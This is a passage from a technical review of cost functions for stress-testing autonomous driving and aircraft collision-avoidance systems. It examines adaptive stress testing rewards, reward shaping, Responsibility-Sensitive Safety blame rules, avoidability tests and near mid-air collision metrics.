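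The other earlier cost, c(x) − λp(x), would always rank failures ahead of likely near misses if c(x) were lower for every failure than for every safe run by more than λ times the highest possible density. A continuous measure such as signed distance has no such gap, because a run can miss or hit by only a millimetre.

The AST cost creates the gap with a constant. In the survey's version, a step costs 0 if it reaches a failure, λ if time runs out without one, and log p(x_t | s_t) otherwise, where λ is now a penalty for finding no failure. The last term should be −log p(x_t | s_t). As written, steps with densities of 0.1 and 0.001 would cost −2.3 and −6.9, so minimising the cost would favour the rarer disturbance. Lee and colleagues correctly use log p in a reward to be maximised, and the survey appears to have turned that reward into a cost without changing this term's sign.

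With the sign corrected, failures rank above safe runs if λ exceeds the largest amount by which the step costs of a failure can exceed those of a safe run. Normally distributed disturbances can be arbitrarily unlikely, so strictly no finite λ is enough, but a large one works in practice. λ must also outweigh any negative step costs in safe runs, which occur when the probability density is greater than 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at a density of about 4, where −log p is about −1.4. The step costs of a safe run with 100 such steps add up to about −140, while those of a run that ends early in a collision add up to a less negative total. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) makes the constants very large for a similar reason, so that the search finds a failure before it starts to refine one.

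The Mahalanobis penalty avoids negative step costs, but it does not rank failures by likelihood, so the collision with the best reward is not necessarily the most likely one. The penalty is log(1 + M), whereas the log-likelihood of a normal distribution falls by M²/2. A collision that requires one disturbance with M = 8 has a total penalty of 2.2, and one that requires four disturbances with M = 1 has a total penalty of 2.8, so the first gets the better reward. But their log-likelihoods fall by 32 and 2, which makes the second about 10^13 times more likely.

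### Searching without the distance term

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested how well the search works without a distance to guide it. Every run without a collision then receives the same large penalty, and the only other signal is the step penalty, which discourages unusual disturbances. If a collision requires such disturbances, the step penalty leads the agent away from it.

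They added a third method, Go-Explore, which other researchers had developed for hard exploration problems such as the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring. Go-Explore keeps an archive of points reached in earlier runs, picks one, returns to it by replaying the same disturbances, and continues from there at random. It favours points that have promising results or that it has rarely visited. In this version, each archive entry is a step number and a rounded disturbance, so the method does not need to see the simulator's state.

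The three methods had 100 iterations each on three versions of the crosswalk:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance term | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's starting distance | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Time steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | found failures | none | none |
| Tree search | found failures | found failures | none |
| Go-Explore | found failures | found failures | found failures |

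The first two columns differ in the pedestrian's starting point as well as the distance term, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the distance term. Koren and Kochenderfer designed the easy version so that a collision happens if every disturbance takes its average value. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, the car starts 35 m from the crosswalk at 11.2 m/s. If it does so here too, it arrives after 3.1 seconds. A pedestrian who starts 4 m from the centre of the lane and walks at 1.4 m/s gets there after 2.9 seconds, in time to be hit. From 6 m away the walk takes 4.3 seconds, so the search has to find unusual disturbances that cause a collision.

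The distance term may therefore have contributed little in the easy version, where the expected behaviour already causes a crash. Removing the term from the easy version or adding it to the medium one would test this, but the paper reports neither experiment. The budget may also have mattered. If the batches of 500 count simulation steps, deep reinforcement learning had 50,000 steps, a sixteenth of what it used in the earlier study. In that study, it used the distance term and found a collision from the 2 m start, where the expected behaviour alone does not cause one. Distance may therefore matter a lot to this method, but the two studies also used different networks and training algorithms.

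The medium and hard versions make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the time step, which doubles the number of choices in a run of the same duration. Tree search succeeded with 50 steps but failed with 100, while Go-Explore succeeded with both. Without guidance, the length of the disturbance trajectory can determine whether a method finds anything.

The paper is also inconsistent about the weight it gave distance in the easy version. The end-of-run reward is −α − β × distance. A table gives β as 1,000, while the text gives β as −10,000 and α as −100,000. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* prints the same negative values. Taken literally, they would reward the agent for missing, and more for missing by a greater distance, so the minus signs are presumably a mistake. If α is 100,000, runs that end 3 m and 20 m away receive −103,000 and −120,000 when β is 1,000, or −130,000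 and −300,000 when β is 10,000. Both values of β rank the runs in the same order, but anyone trying to reproduce the experiment would have to guess which scale to use.

The best method for finding a failure was not necessarily the best for finding a likely one. Of the three methods, deep reinforcement learning found the most likely failures in the easy version, and Go-Explore found the least likely. In the medium version, tree search did better than Go-Explore. Koren and Kochenderfer then improved every failure with the backwards algorithm, which trains a network from the last step of a known failure, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. This keeps the training close to a collision. The distance term matters less at this stage because a failure has already been found.

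### Rewarding each step towards the pedestrian

Distance can also guide the agent throughout a run, for example through a reward at every step for being close to the car. With such a reward, though, the agent may gain more by staying close for a long time than by causing a collision, which ends the run. *Dynasto* (2026), which tests a simulated highway driver, includes a reward of this kind. At each step the adversary receives more reward the further it moves inside the safe distance, and a collision that meets the study's validity rules adds a bonus of 30.

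Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids the problem. Potential-based shaping gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 and Φ equal to minus the distance, the agent earns one point for each metre by which it closes in and loses one for each metre by which it moves away. Going from 20 m to 3 m earns 17 points, and going back costs 17, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth or by lingering. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this kind of term leaves the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) unchanged. They also showed that any other kind of added reward can change it, unless one makes further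 assumptions about the problem.

In simulations that end, the guarantee needs one more condition. Over a whole run with γ = 1, the shaping terms cancel until only Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The first state is fixed, but the last depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1, shaping makes them worth 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to choose the worse one. Setting the potential of the last state to zero fixes this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that this also applies when a run stops after a fixed number of steps, as an unsuccessful crosswalk run does.

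In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021), Moss, Gupta and colleagues added shaping to AST in six driving scenarios, based on the distance between the two agents' centres. They rely on the guarantee, but their formula does not set the last potential to zero. Over a run, their shaping therefore adds the starting distance minus the final distance. For runs without a collision, the reward already subtracted the final distance once, so shaping doubles its weight. Shaping also changes the ranking of collisions. With the car and pedestrian of the previous section, the centres are 1.2 m apart in a side impact and 2.55 m apart in a head-on one. This gives the side impact 1.35 more points, so it can outrank a head-on collision that is up to 3.9 times as likely.

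Their basic reward also lacks the large constant that makes failures score higher than misses. A failure earns 0 and a miss loses only its final distance, so a run that ends 3 m away loses 3 points. In the intersection scenario, the most likely failures had an average log-likelihood of about −207, and a harmless run with ordinary disturbances could easily score better than that. This does not affect the failure count, because a separate collision test identifies failures.

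Moss and colleagues used tree search, with five random seeds and 1,000 runs per search:

| Scenario | Failure rate without shaping | Failure rate with shaping | First failure, random search (run no.) | First failure, tree search with shaping (run no.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 34.1% | 34.1% | 84 | 59 |
| Head-on turn at a T-junction | 17.0% | 17.1% | 71 | 35 |
| Left turn at a T-junction | 74.7% | 74.9% | 15 | 8 |
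| Stopping on a highway | 7.5% | 8.6% | 36 | 30 |
| Merging onto a highway | 9.3% | 10.1% | 207 | 292 |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 74.3% | 69.7% | 6 | 6 |

They describe shaping as a small improvement, but the differences in failure rate are well within the variation between seeds. A small effect is to be expected when shaping is combined with tree search. When the search compares two disturbances at the same fork, both start from the same distance. If it then plays each run to the end, shaping only adds another copy of the final distance, which was already in the reward. Shaping can help more with methods that learn from individual steps, before they know how the run will end, but even then it is not always enough. In a simple grid puzzle, Müller and Kudenko used the best possible potential, and the learner still failed to converge within 100,000 steps when its initial value estimates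 were too high or too low.

The last two columns of the table compare guided search with random search. Tree search had a much higher failure rate in all six scenarios, but it reached its first failure sooner in only four, and the averages vary so much between seeds that even those gains are uncertain. In these scenarios, tree search would have been little help to a tester who needs just one counterexample, and more help to one who wants many failures or likely ones.

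Distance proved more useful as an input to the agent. In the highway stopping scenario, Moss and colleagues trained one network on the full state of the simulation and another on only the current distance. With the first, 99.0% of runs ended in failure, and with the second, 97.3%, compared with 7.5% for tree search without shaping. The failures the distance-only network found by itself were much less likely than those from tree search. When tree search completed its runs with that network instead of random choices, 99.1% of runs failed and the best failures were about as likely as before.

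## Collisions the tested car could not have avoided

In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian rather than the car for the collisions their search found. When the pedestrian starts 2 m from the centre of the lane, both search methods make the pedestrian enter the road and then turn towards the car. In the collision found by tree search, the pedestrian nearly stops and then veers hard left into the car. The scenario with two pedestrians ends similarly. Koren and colleagues concluded that the car's designer cannot learn what to change from such crashes.

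The crash from the 4 m start was more useful. The pedestrian simply kept walking, and the designer can prevent the crash by making the car respond to people who have not yet stepped off the kerb.

### Why distance leads to blameless crashes

The distance between a car and a pedestrian is the same whichever of them closed the gap. If a pedestrian walks into the bumper of a car standing at a crosswalk, the signed distance drops below zero and the run is a counterexample. If the car brakes far too late and stops 0.5 m short of a child, the cost is 0.5 and the run counts as safe, although the car's designer would much rather know about this run than the first.

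The tester also controls the pedestrian directly but the car only indirectly. Moving the pedestrian 1 m towards a stationary car shortens the gap by 1 m, whereas a sensor error shortens it only if the error gets through the filter and makes the car brake differently. An optimiser therefore shortens the gap faster by steering the pedestrian. The likelihood penalty in AST discourages violent swerves, but if every collision in a scenario needs a swerve, AST can at best return the collision with the gentlest swerve.

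*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) ran AST with the usual distance reward on a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that AST returned, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

Some crashes that are not the tested car's fault result from how the simulated traffic behaves rather than from the search. *AETHER* (2026), a test bed for driving software, compares runs in which the other vehicles replay recorded movements with runs in which they react. Under replay, 98% of the 200 vehicle collisions that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² just before only 6% of them. Reactive traffic lowered the rate of not-at-fault collisions by 0.28 per run and did not clearly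 change the rate of at-fault ones. A tester can therefore remove crashes of this sort by using reactive traffic, without changing the cost function.

### A duty to keep a safe distance

Koren and colleagues proposed counting only the collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility. Corso, Du and colleagues took their definition from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but the car may still be in accidents it did not cause.

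For a car following another, the safe distance is

d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v₂²/(2b_max)).

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed, v₂ is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time (not robustness, in this formula). The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate, b_max, while the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate, a, until it responds and then brakes at b_min, the lowest rate the rules allow.

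Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m before it responds, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m. If the rules required the rear car to brake at 8 m/s² too, the safe distance would be 12.8 m.

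Being closer than this does not by itself put a car at fault. RSS defines a similar safe distance sideways, and a car has to respond only when both distances are too short. It must then respond in the direction that became unsafe last. If that is lengthwise, it must brake at b_min or harder once the response time is over. If a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the car only has to avoid moving towards them.

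Corso, Du and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the preceding time steps. In the reward for unsuccessful runs, they also replaced the distance term with one based on f_imp, the fraction of steps with an improper response. As printed, this reward is −α − β × f_imp. With their usual values of α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, a run with no improper steps gets −10,000 and one with 25% improper steps gets −10,250, so the search would favour good driving. The last term presumably should have a plus sign. Even then, it would guide the search less than distance does, because f_imp is zero in every run that never becomes dangerous.

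They trained a reinforcement learning agent with each reward, sampled 1,000 disturbance trajectories from each agent and kept those that ended in a collision. With the distance reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, it responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one collision, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Because the same RSS rules defined the reward and graded the results, the experiment confirms that the search can find the failures it is rewarded for, but gives little evidence about whether RSS is the right standard for judging the car's response.

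Whether the car is at fault also depends heavily on the parameters. Corso, Du and colleagues set the response time to zero, because the simulated car reacts at once, and b_min to 0.7 g, or 6.9 m/s². At 11.17 m/s, the safe distance to a pedestrian standing in the lane is then 9.1 m. With the parameters of the worked example, it would be 24.3 m, so a car that starts to brake 15 m away would be at fault under those parameters but not under the ones Corso, Du and colleagues chose.

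In a separate experiment, they left blame out of the reward and gave each new failure a bonus for differing from earlier ones. The bonus is proportional to the average distance between the new path and the earlier paths. On the crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians, tree search returned these failures:

| Type of failure | Distance reward | With bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
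| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving. The drawback is that a run's score depends on what the search has already found, so it is no longer a fixed function of the disturbance trajectory.

*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) combines RSS with distance. It tests an emergency braking system at a pedestrian crossing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The reward has three parts: between −0.01 and 0.01 for the number of time steps in which the pedestrian was closer than the RSS safe distance, between −0.01 and 0.01 for the final distance, and 0.25 for a collision. A run with a collision scores at least 0.23 and a run without one at most 0.02, so any threshold in between separates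 them. But the RSS part uses only the safe distance and does not check whether the car responded properly, and a collision adds 0.25 whoever caused it.

The search still found an informative crash, in which the braking system could not see a slow pedestrian because its field of view was short. The limits on the pedestrian's motion probably contributed more to this result than RSS did. The search could only choose a walking speed close to 1.46 m/s and an acceleration of at most 0.1 m/s², so it could not make the pedestrian move suddenly toward the car.

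### Limits on the disturbances

AST has no such limits; it penalises unlikely movements but does not forbid them. In *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) object that AST's pedestrians can therefore follow jerky, unrealistic paths.

Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020) studied firm limits in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, such as the rule that a driver should never press the throttle and the brake at the same time. They first ran a standard falsification tool without this constraint, 30 times on each of 13 requirements for a car's automatic transmission. It found 264 counterexamples, of which only three satisfied the constraint.

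The crudest way to enforce a constraint is to discard every disturbance trajectory that breaks it, which specialists call the death penalty. It gives the optimiser no direction back to the permitted trajectories. Zhang and colleagues instead tried building the constraint into the specification: if the inputs keep to the constraint, then the system meets its requirement. Only a permitted input that makes the system fail can violate this. Write m for the margin by which the inputs keep to the constraint and r for the margin by which the system meets the requirement. The cost is then

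c = max(−m, r),

which is negative exactly when the inputs are permitted and the system fails. The RSS version of a failure would fit the same pattern, with the signed distance as one term and the permitted fraction of improper steps minus f_imp as the other. The drawback is that the larger term hides the smaller. If the inputs break the constraint by 40 units and the car is 15 km/h below its speed limit, the cost is 40, and it stays at 40 if the car gets closer to the limit.

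Their alternative gives the constraint strict priority:

c = B⌈(B − 1)T₁⌉ + (B − 1)T₂.

T₁ measures how badly the inputs break the constraint, from 0 (not at all) to 1. T₂ measures how far the system is from failing, from 0 (it fails) to 1. The brackets mean rounding up. With B = 10, any run that breaks the constraint, even slightly, has a cost of at least 10, while a run that satisfies it has a cost of at most 9. A run with a cost of zero is a counterexample.

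Strict priority did not always help. For the requirement that the car stay below a speed of 120, the unconstrained search had succeeded in all 30 trials. With the ban on pressing both pedals, strict priority succeeded in only two trials. The method that builds the constraint into the specification succeeded in 18, which shows that permitted counterexamples existed. For a requirement about gear changes during rapid acceleration, strict priority did better, with 16 successes to the other method's eight.

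All of these constraints, like a limit on walking speed, concern only the inputs, so a tool can check them before running a simulation. Checking a ban on walking into a stationary car requires the simulation, because whether the car is stationary isn't known until it runs.

### Ranking the requirements

A tester may also keep several requirements and rank them. Adding their margins is risky, because a large margin on one can outweigh a violation of another. If a car overlaps a pedestrian by 0.1 m while driving 5 km/h below the speed limit, the margins sum to 4.9, which looks safe.

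*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) ranks failures with a rulebook, a diagram whose arrows run from more important rules to less important ones. (Scenic is a language for describing traffic scenes, and VerifAI is a falsification toolkit.) Each run gets one number per rule, with lower numbers for worse violations. Run A counts as a worse failure than run B if, for every rule on which B has the lower number, A has the lower number on a more important rule.

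Take the two runs from earlier in this section, and let the duty to brake properly rank above the ban on contact:

| Run | Braking duty | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks into a stationary car | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Car brakes too late and stops 0.5 m short | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The late stop outranks the collision because it is worse on the more important rule. If the rulebook did not rank the two rules, neither run would outrank the other.

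A single ε cannot sort the runs under a partial ranking like this. Each rule has its own threshold, and the search describes each run by the set of rules it breaks. It keeps each set unless it has found another that ranks as worse. It then samples more often from the parts of the search space that produced the kept sets, with a bonus for parts it has rarely tried.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested the effect of ranking rules at a crossroads with five other vehicles. For each vehicle, a separate rule required its centre to stay at least 5 m from the tested car's centre. With a ranking, the search found violations of four of the five rules, or all five when it ran simulations in parallel. Without a ranking, it found violations of three, or four in parallel. When they merged the rules into one objective that counted a run as unsafe only if it broke all five, the search found no unsafe runs.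 The merged search also used a different sampling method, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference. Because every rule concerned distance, the experiment did not test whether a ranking filters out crashes the tested car was not to blame for.

A ranking also depends on how engineers write each rule as a formula. *ScenicRules* (2026), a newer benchmark with prioritised rules, tried three alternative formulations and found noticeable changes in which behaviour ranked higher and which rule determined the ranking.

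### How blame can hide a failure

In one example from Corso, Du and colleagues, a pedestrian walks towards the road, the car brakes hard, and the two collide at the car's front corner. By the RSS rules the car responds properly at every time step, because the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe only when the pedestrian is already close. A driver who had slowed on seeing someone approach the road might well have avoided the collision, but a search that counts only improper responses would not report it.

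Simpler rules have similar gaps. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, counts a car as not at fault if it is moving at less than 0.1 m/s on contact. This would rightly exclude collisions where a pedestrian walks into a stationary car, but it would also clear a car that stops for no reason in fast traffic and is then hit from behind.

Developers have good reason to study conflicts that someone else starts. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, describe tests made up of such conflicts, in which the car must take urgent evasive action. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Autoware, an open-source driving system, braked late and weakly for a road user crossing away from a crosswalk, and hit them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale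 Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), such crossings had the highest collision rate of all the situations tested, at 26 out of 33. Designers need to see that result even where the law requires the pedestrian to give way.

### Whether a careful driver would have avoided it

Avoidability is a better test than blame for this purpose, because it asks directly whether different driving would have prevented the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, rerun each collision with the other vehicle's path unchanged and a model of a careful driver controlling the tested car's speed. If the model avoids the collision, it counts as a failure of the tested car. Their main model comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, and they check the results against a Japanese model and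 RSS. The table gives the percentage of each generator's collisions that each model would have avoided:

| Scenario generator | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| SafeSim | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| CARS (their own) | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |

All three models would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions generated by CARS, and none would have avoided 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24% count as avoidable depends on the model. For each of the other generators, more than half of the collisions were unavoidable, whichever model is used as the standard.

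Xiao and colleagues say their search aims for attributable collisions, but the reward they print has no term for attribution. It rewards approaching the tested car and hitting it, and they judge attribution afterwards using the UN's careful-driver model. That model can brake but not swerve, so it shows only whether braking would have avoided the collision. At roundabouts, where braking helps less, the model would have avoided only 57.5% of the collisions. The study includes no pedestrians, so its figures do not apply to the crosswalk.

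One test saves computation by not running a second simulation. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had either 5 m of free space to one side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres of clear road ahead, where v is its speed in m/s. At 20 m/s, that distance is 32.3 m. They chose these numbers themselves and call the test a rough proxy. It can be badly wrong about rear-end collisions. If a stationary car is rammed from behind on an empty road, the collision counts as avoidable because the car had more than 1.5 m of clear road ahead. The test counted 40% of their own method's collisions as avoidable with one setting for the tested car's speed and 80% with another.

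These tests apply only after the search has found a collision, so they can't stop the search from wasting time on unavoidable ones. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues compared two ways of finding collisions that another configuration of the same driving system would avoid. Searching for a collision first and a better configuration second sometimes found no avoidable collisions, because the first search had converged on crashes too severe for any configuration to prevent. Searching for both at once found more avoidable collisions, including in cases where the two-step search had found none.

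## Near mid-air collisions: a failure defined by two distances

Aviation engineers count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) whenever two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time, so two aircraft can fail a safety test without touching. The specification limits two distances, but a cost function has to return one number.

Lee and colleagues used this definition to stress-test prototypes of ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners already carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and advise the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled software, so the testers could run them but not inspect their internal state.

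In the simulated encounters, every aircraft carries ACAS X and has perfect sensors. The disturbance trajectory consists of how the pilots intend to accelerate, climb and turn without advice. For two-aircraft encounters, the probability model comes from radar recordings of US airspace. Pilots always obey an advisory, but they start to respond only after five seconds, or three if it changes an earlier one. As in the crosswalk example, the reward adds up the log-likelihoods of the disturbances and subtracts a distance if the run ends safely. Here that distance is a true miss distance, the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest approach.

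### A cylinder and a sphere

An NMAC occurs when the second aircraft enters a flat cylinder around the first, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall. A threshold on straight-line distance corresponds to a sphere, and no sphere has the same boundary as the cylinder. Let h be the horizontal distance and v the vertical distance, both in feet. The table compares straight-line distance with two costs that do match the definition:

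| Position of the second aircraft | NMAC? | Straight-line distance | max(h/500, v/100), ε = 1 | max(h − 500, v − 100), ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ft directly above | no | 150 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 400 ft across, 90 ft up | yes | 410 | 0.9 | −10 |
| 520 ft across, 50 ft up | no | 522 | 1.04 | 20 |
| 400 ft directly above | no | 400 | 4 | 300 |
| 1,000 ft across, same altitude | no | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |

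In the first two rows, the failure has the larger straight-line distance. A threshold above 410 ft would mark both rows as failures, a threshold of 150 ft or less would mark neither, and any threshold in between would misclassify both. A distance below 100 ft is always an NMAC and a distance of 510 ft or more never is, but at distances in between, it depends on the direction of the separation.

Taking the larger of two terms solves this, as it did for the ban on pressing both pedals, because both terms must then be below the threshold for a failure. The two costs in the last columns therefore identify the same failures, but they rank safe positions differently. The ratio counts 100 ft of altitude the same as 500 ft of horizontal distance, so it puts the aircraft 1,000 ft to the side closer to failure than the one 400 ft above. The difference counts all feet equally and reverses that order.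 A standard climb advisory calls for 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s, whereas aircraft can close horizontally at several hundred feet per second. A foot of vertical separation therefore takes longer to close than a foot of horizontal separation, so the ratio is probably the better guide.

For a whole run, the cost based on the ratio is

c(x) = min over t of max(h(t)/500, v(t)/100).

The larger ratio has to be found at each moment before the minimum is taken over the run. Suppose two aircraft cross in altitude while they are 16,000 ft apart, and one later passes 300 ft directly above the other. The larger ratio is 32 at the first moment and 3 at the second, so the run is safe. A tester who first took the smallest h and the smallest v over the run would get zero for both and report an NMAC that never happened. Altitude crossings are common in these encounters, so this would be an easy mistake.

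*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes the horizontal geometry by the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, at which point they must be separated vertically. A tester could use the vertical distance at that moment as the cost, with a threshold of 100 ft. This cost would be simple, but it would be undefined for aircraft that never come within 500 ft horizontally. It would also ignore changes in vertical distance inside the cylinder. At a closing speed of 800 ft/s, an aircraft takes up to 1.25 s to cross the cylinder, long enough to gain 31 ft if it is climbing at 25 ft/s.

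The ratio is easy to adapt to other limits. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the version of ACAS X for small drones. A failure there means coming within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically of another aircraft, so the matching cost is max(h/50, v/15), again with a threshold of 1.

### What straight-line distance can get wrong

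At each step, Lee and colleagues' simulator returns the probability density of the disturbances, the miss distance, and a separate yes-or-no value for whether an NMAC has occurred. They use that value, not the distance, to decide which runs failed. As in the AST Toolbox, the distance can therefore lead the search in the wrong direction without causing a run to be mislabeled.

They call the distance a good metric because it falls as the trajectories get closer and reaches its minimum at an NMAC, but the first two rows of the table show that the minimum is not always at an NMAC. The search also ranks a pass 150 ft overhead, with a penalty of 150, ahead of a pass 520 ft across and 50 ft up, with a penalty of 522. Yet the second pass would become an NMAC if it were slightly more than 20 ft closer, while the first would have to be slightly more than 50 ft closer.

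The mismatch probably matters less when the aircraft are far apart. When they are 5,000 ft apart horizontally and 500 ft apart vertically, the straight-line distance is 5,025 ft, so it mostly reflects the horizontal distance, as the ratio does. Lee and colleagues don't report a search using a cost that matches the cylinder, so the harm from the mismatch is unknown.

An imperfect distance is still likely to be much better than none. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, began with a reward of minus infinity for every run without an NMAC. Searching with that reward is largely random sampling, so they used the miss distance in all their ACAS X experiments.

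### Adding feet to log-likelihoods

The reward adds a distance, which has units, to a log-likelihood. Changing the unit of distance can therefore change which run the search returns.

In one of the NMACs that Lee and colleagues found, the aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot of the lower one has begun to respond to the advice to climb. The probability density of this encounter is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The 2015 version of the reward gives a failure 0, so the encounter scores ln(5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about −40. Compare it with a harmless run that has a density of 10⁻¹³, and so a log-likelihood of −30, in which the aircraft pass 510 ft apart:

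| Unit of distance | Penalty for passing 510 ft apart | Total for the harmless run | Total for the NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | −510 | −540 | −40 |
| Nautical miles | −0.08 | −30.08 | −40 |

When distance is measured in feet, the search ranks the near mid-air collision (NMAC) well above the harmless near miss, which would have to be about 10²²¹ times more likely than the NMAC to outrank it. In nautical miles, the near miss would only have to be 9% more likely, and the search would return it as the best result.

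Lee and colleagues appear to have used feet, because their plots show positions in feet and the average best reward in the 2015 tests was between roughly −2,200 and −1,400, far too low for nautical miles. With feet, the reward works even if a failure earns 0, because a safe run has a miss distance of at least 100 ft and would need a density above 10²⁶ to outrank the NMAC in the table. The later paper allows any non-negative reward for a failure and advises making the gap between failures and misses large enough, but it doesn't give the value used in the experiments.

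Probability densities have units too. If the density refers to turn rates in radians per second, the unit in some of the plots, switching to degrees per second would divide it by 57.3 at every step in which the model draws a turn rate. This would not change the order of runs of equal length, but an NMAC ends a run early. The encounter in the table ends after 36 seconds. Another, with a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, ends after 48 seconds and is 12 times as likely. In degrees, its 12 extra steps would divide its density by a further factor of about 10²¹, reversing the order. The "most likely failure" can therefore depend on the choice of units when failures occur at different times.

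Dividing the distance by a fixed reference length removes the first of these problems. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) does this in a reward for training software to keep aircraft apart, and adds a separate large penalty for an NMAC. Someone still has to choose the distance's weight, but it no longer depends on whether the simulator uses feet or miles.

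### One update per second

The ACAS X simulator updates the aircraft once per second. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude close at 800 ft/s (474 knots) on paths that pass 400 ft apart. They are within 500 ft of each other from 300 ft before the closest point to 300 ft after it, because 300² + 400² = 500². The NMAC therefore lasts 600/800 = 0.75 s, and one time in four it begins and ends between two updates. In those cases the smallest recorded distance is between 500 and 566 ft, so the run counts as safe. The separate NMAC check misses these NMACs too, because it uses the same once-per-second positions.

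At this speed, passes less than 300 ft apart last more than a second, so the simulator detects them all. If the passing distances were spread evenly between 0 and 500 ft, it would miss about 12% of the NMACs.

Having two limits makes the problem worse. In one encounter, the aircraft closed vertically at more than 140 ft/s. At 140 ft/s, they are within 100 ft vertically for 1.4 s. If they are also closing horizontally on a direct course at 800 ft/s, they are within 500 ft horizontally for 1.25 s. The NMAC lasts only while both conditions hold, which may be much shorter than either duration.

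The time-step bound from the pedestrian example applies to each distance separately. To catch every NMAC at these speeds, the tester would have to widen the limits by half a second of motion, to 900 ft and 170 ft. The enlarged cylinder has 5.5 times the original volume, so it would produce many false alarms. Continuous collision detection is more precise, and easy here because the simulator holds each aircraft's velocity constant during each one-second step. A quadratic equation gives the interval in which h is below 500 ft, and a linear one gives the interval in which v is below 100 ft. If the two intervals overlap within the step, there was an NMAC.

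### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches with two aircraft and 100 with three, each from a different starting position. They found NMACs in 18 of the two-aircraft searches and 25 of the three-aircraft searches. These figures are not failure rates for ACAS X, because the testers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to an NMAC, and each search then made up to 2,000 attempts to cause one.

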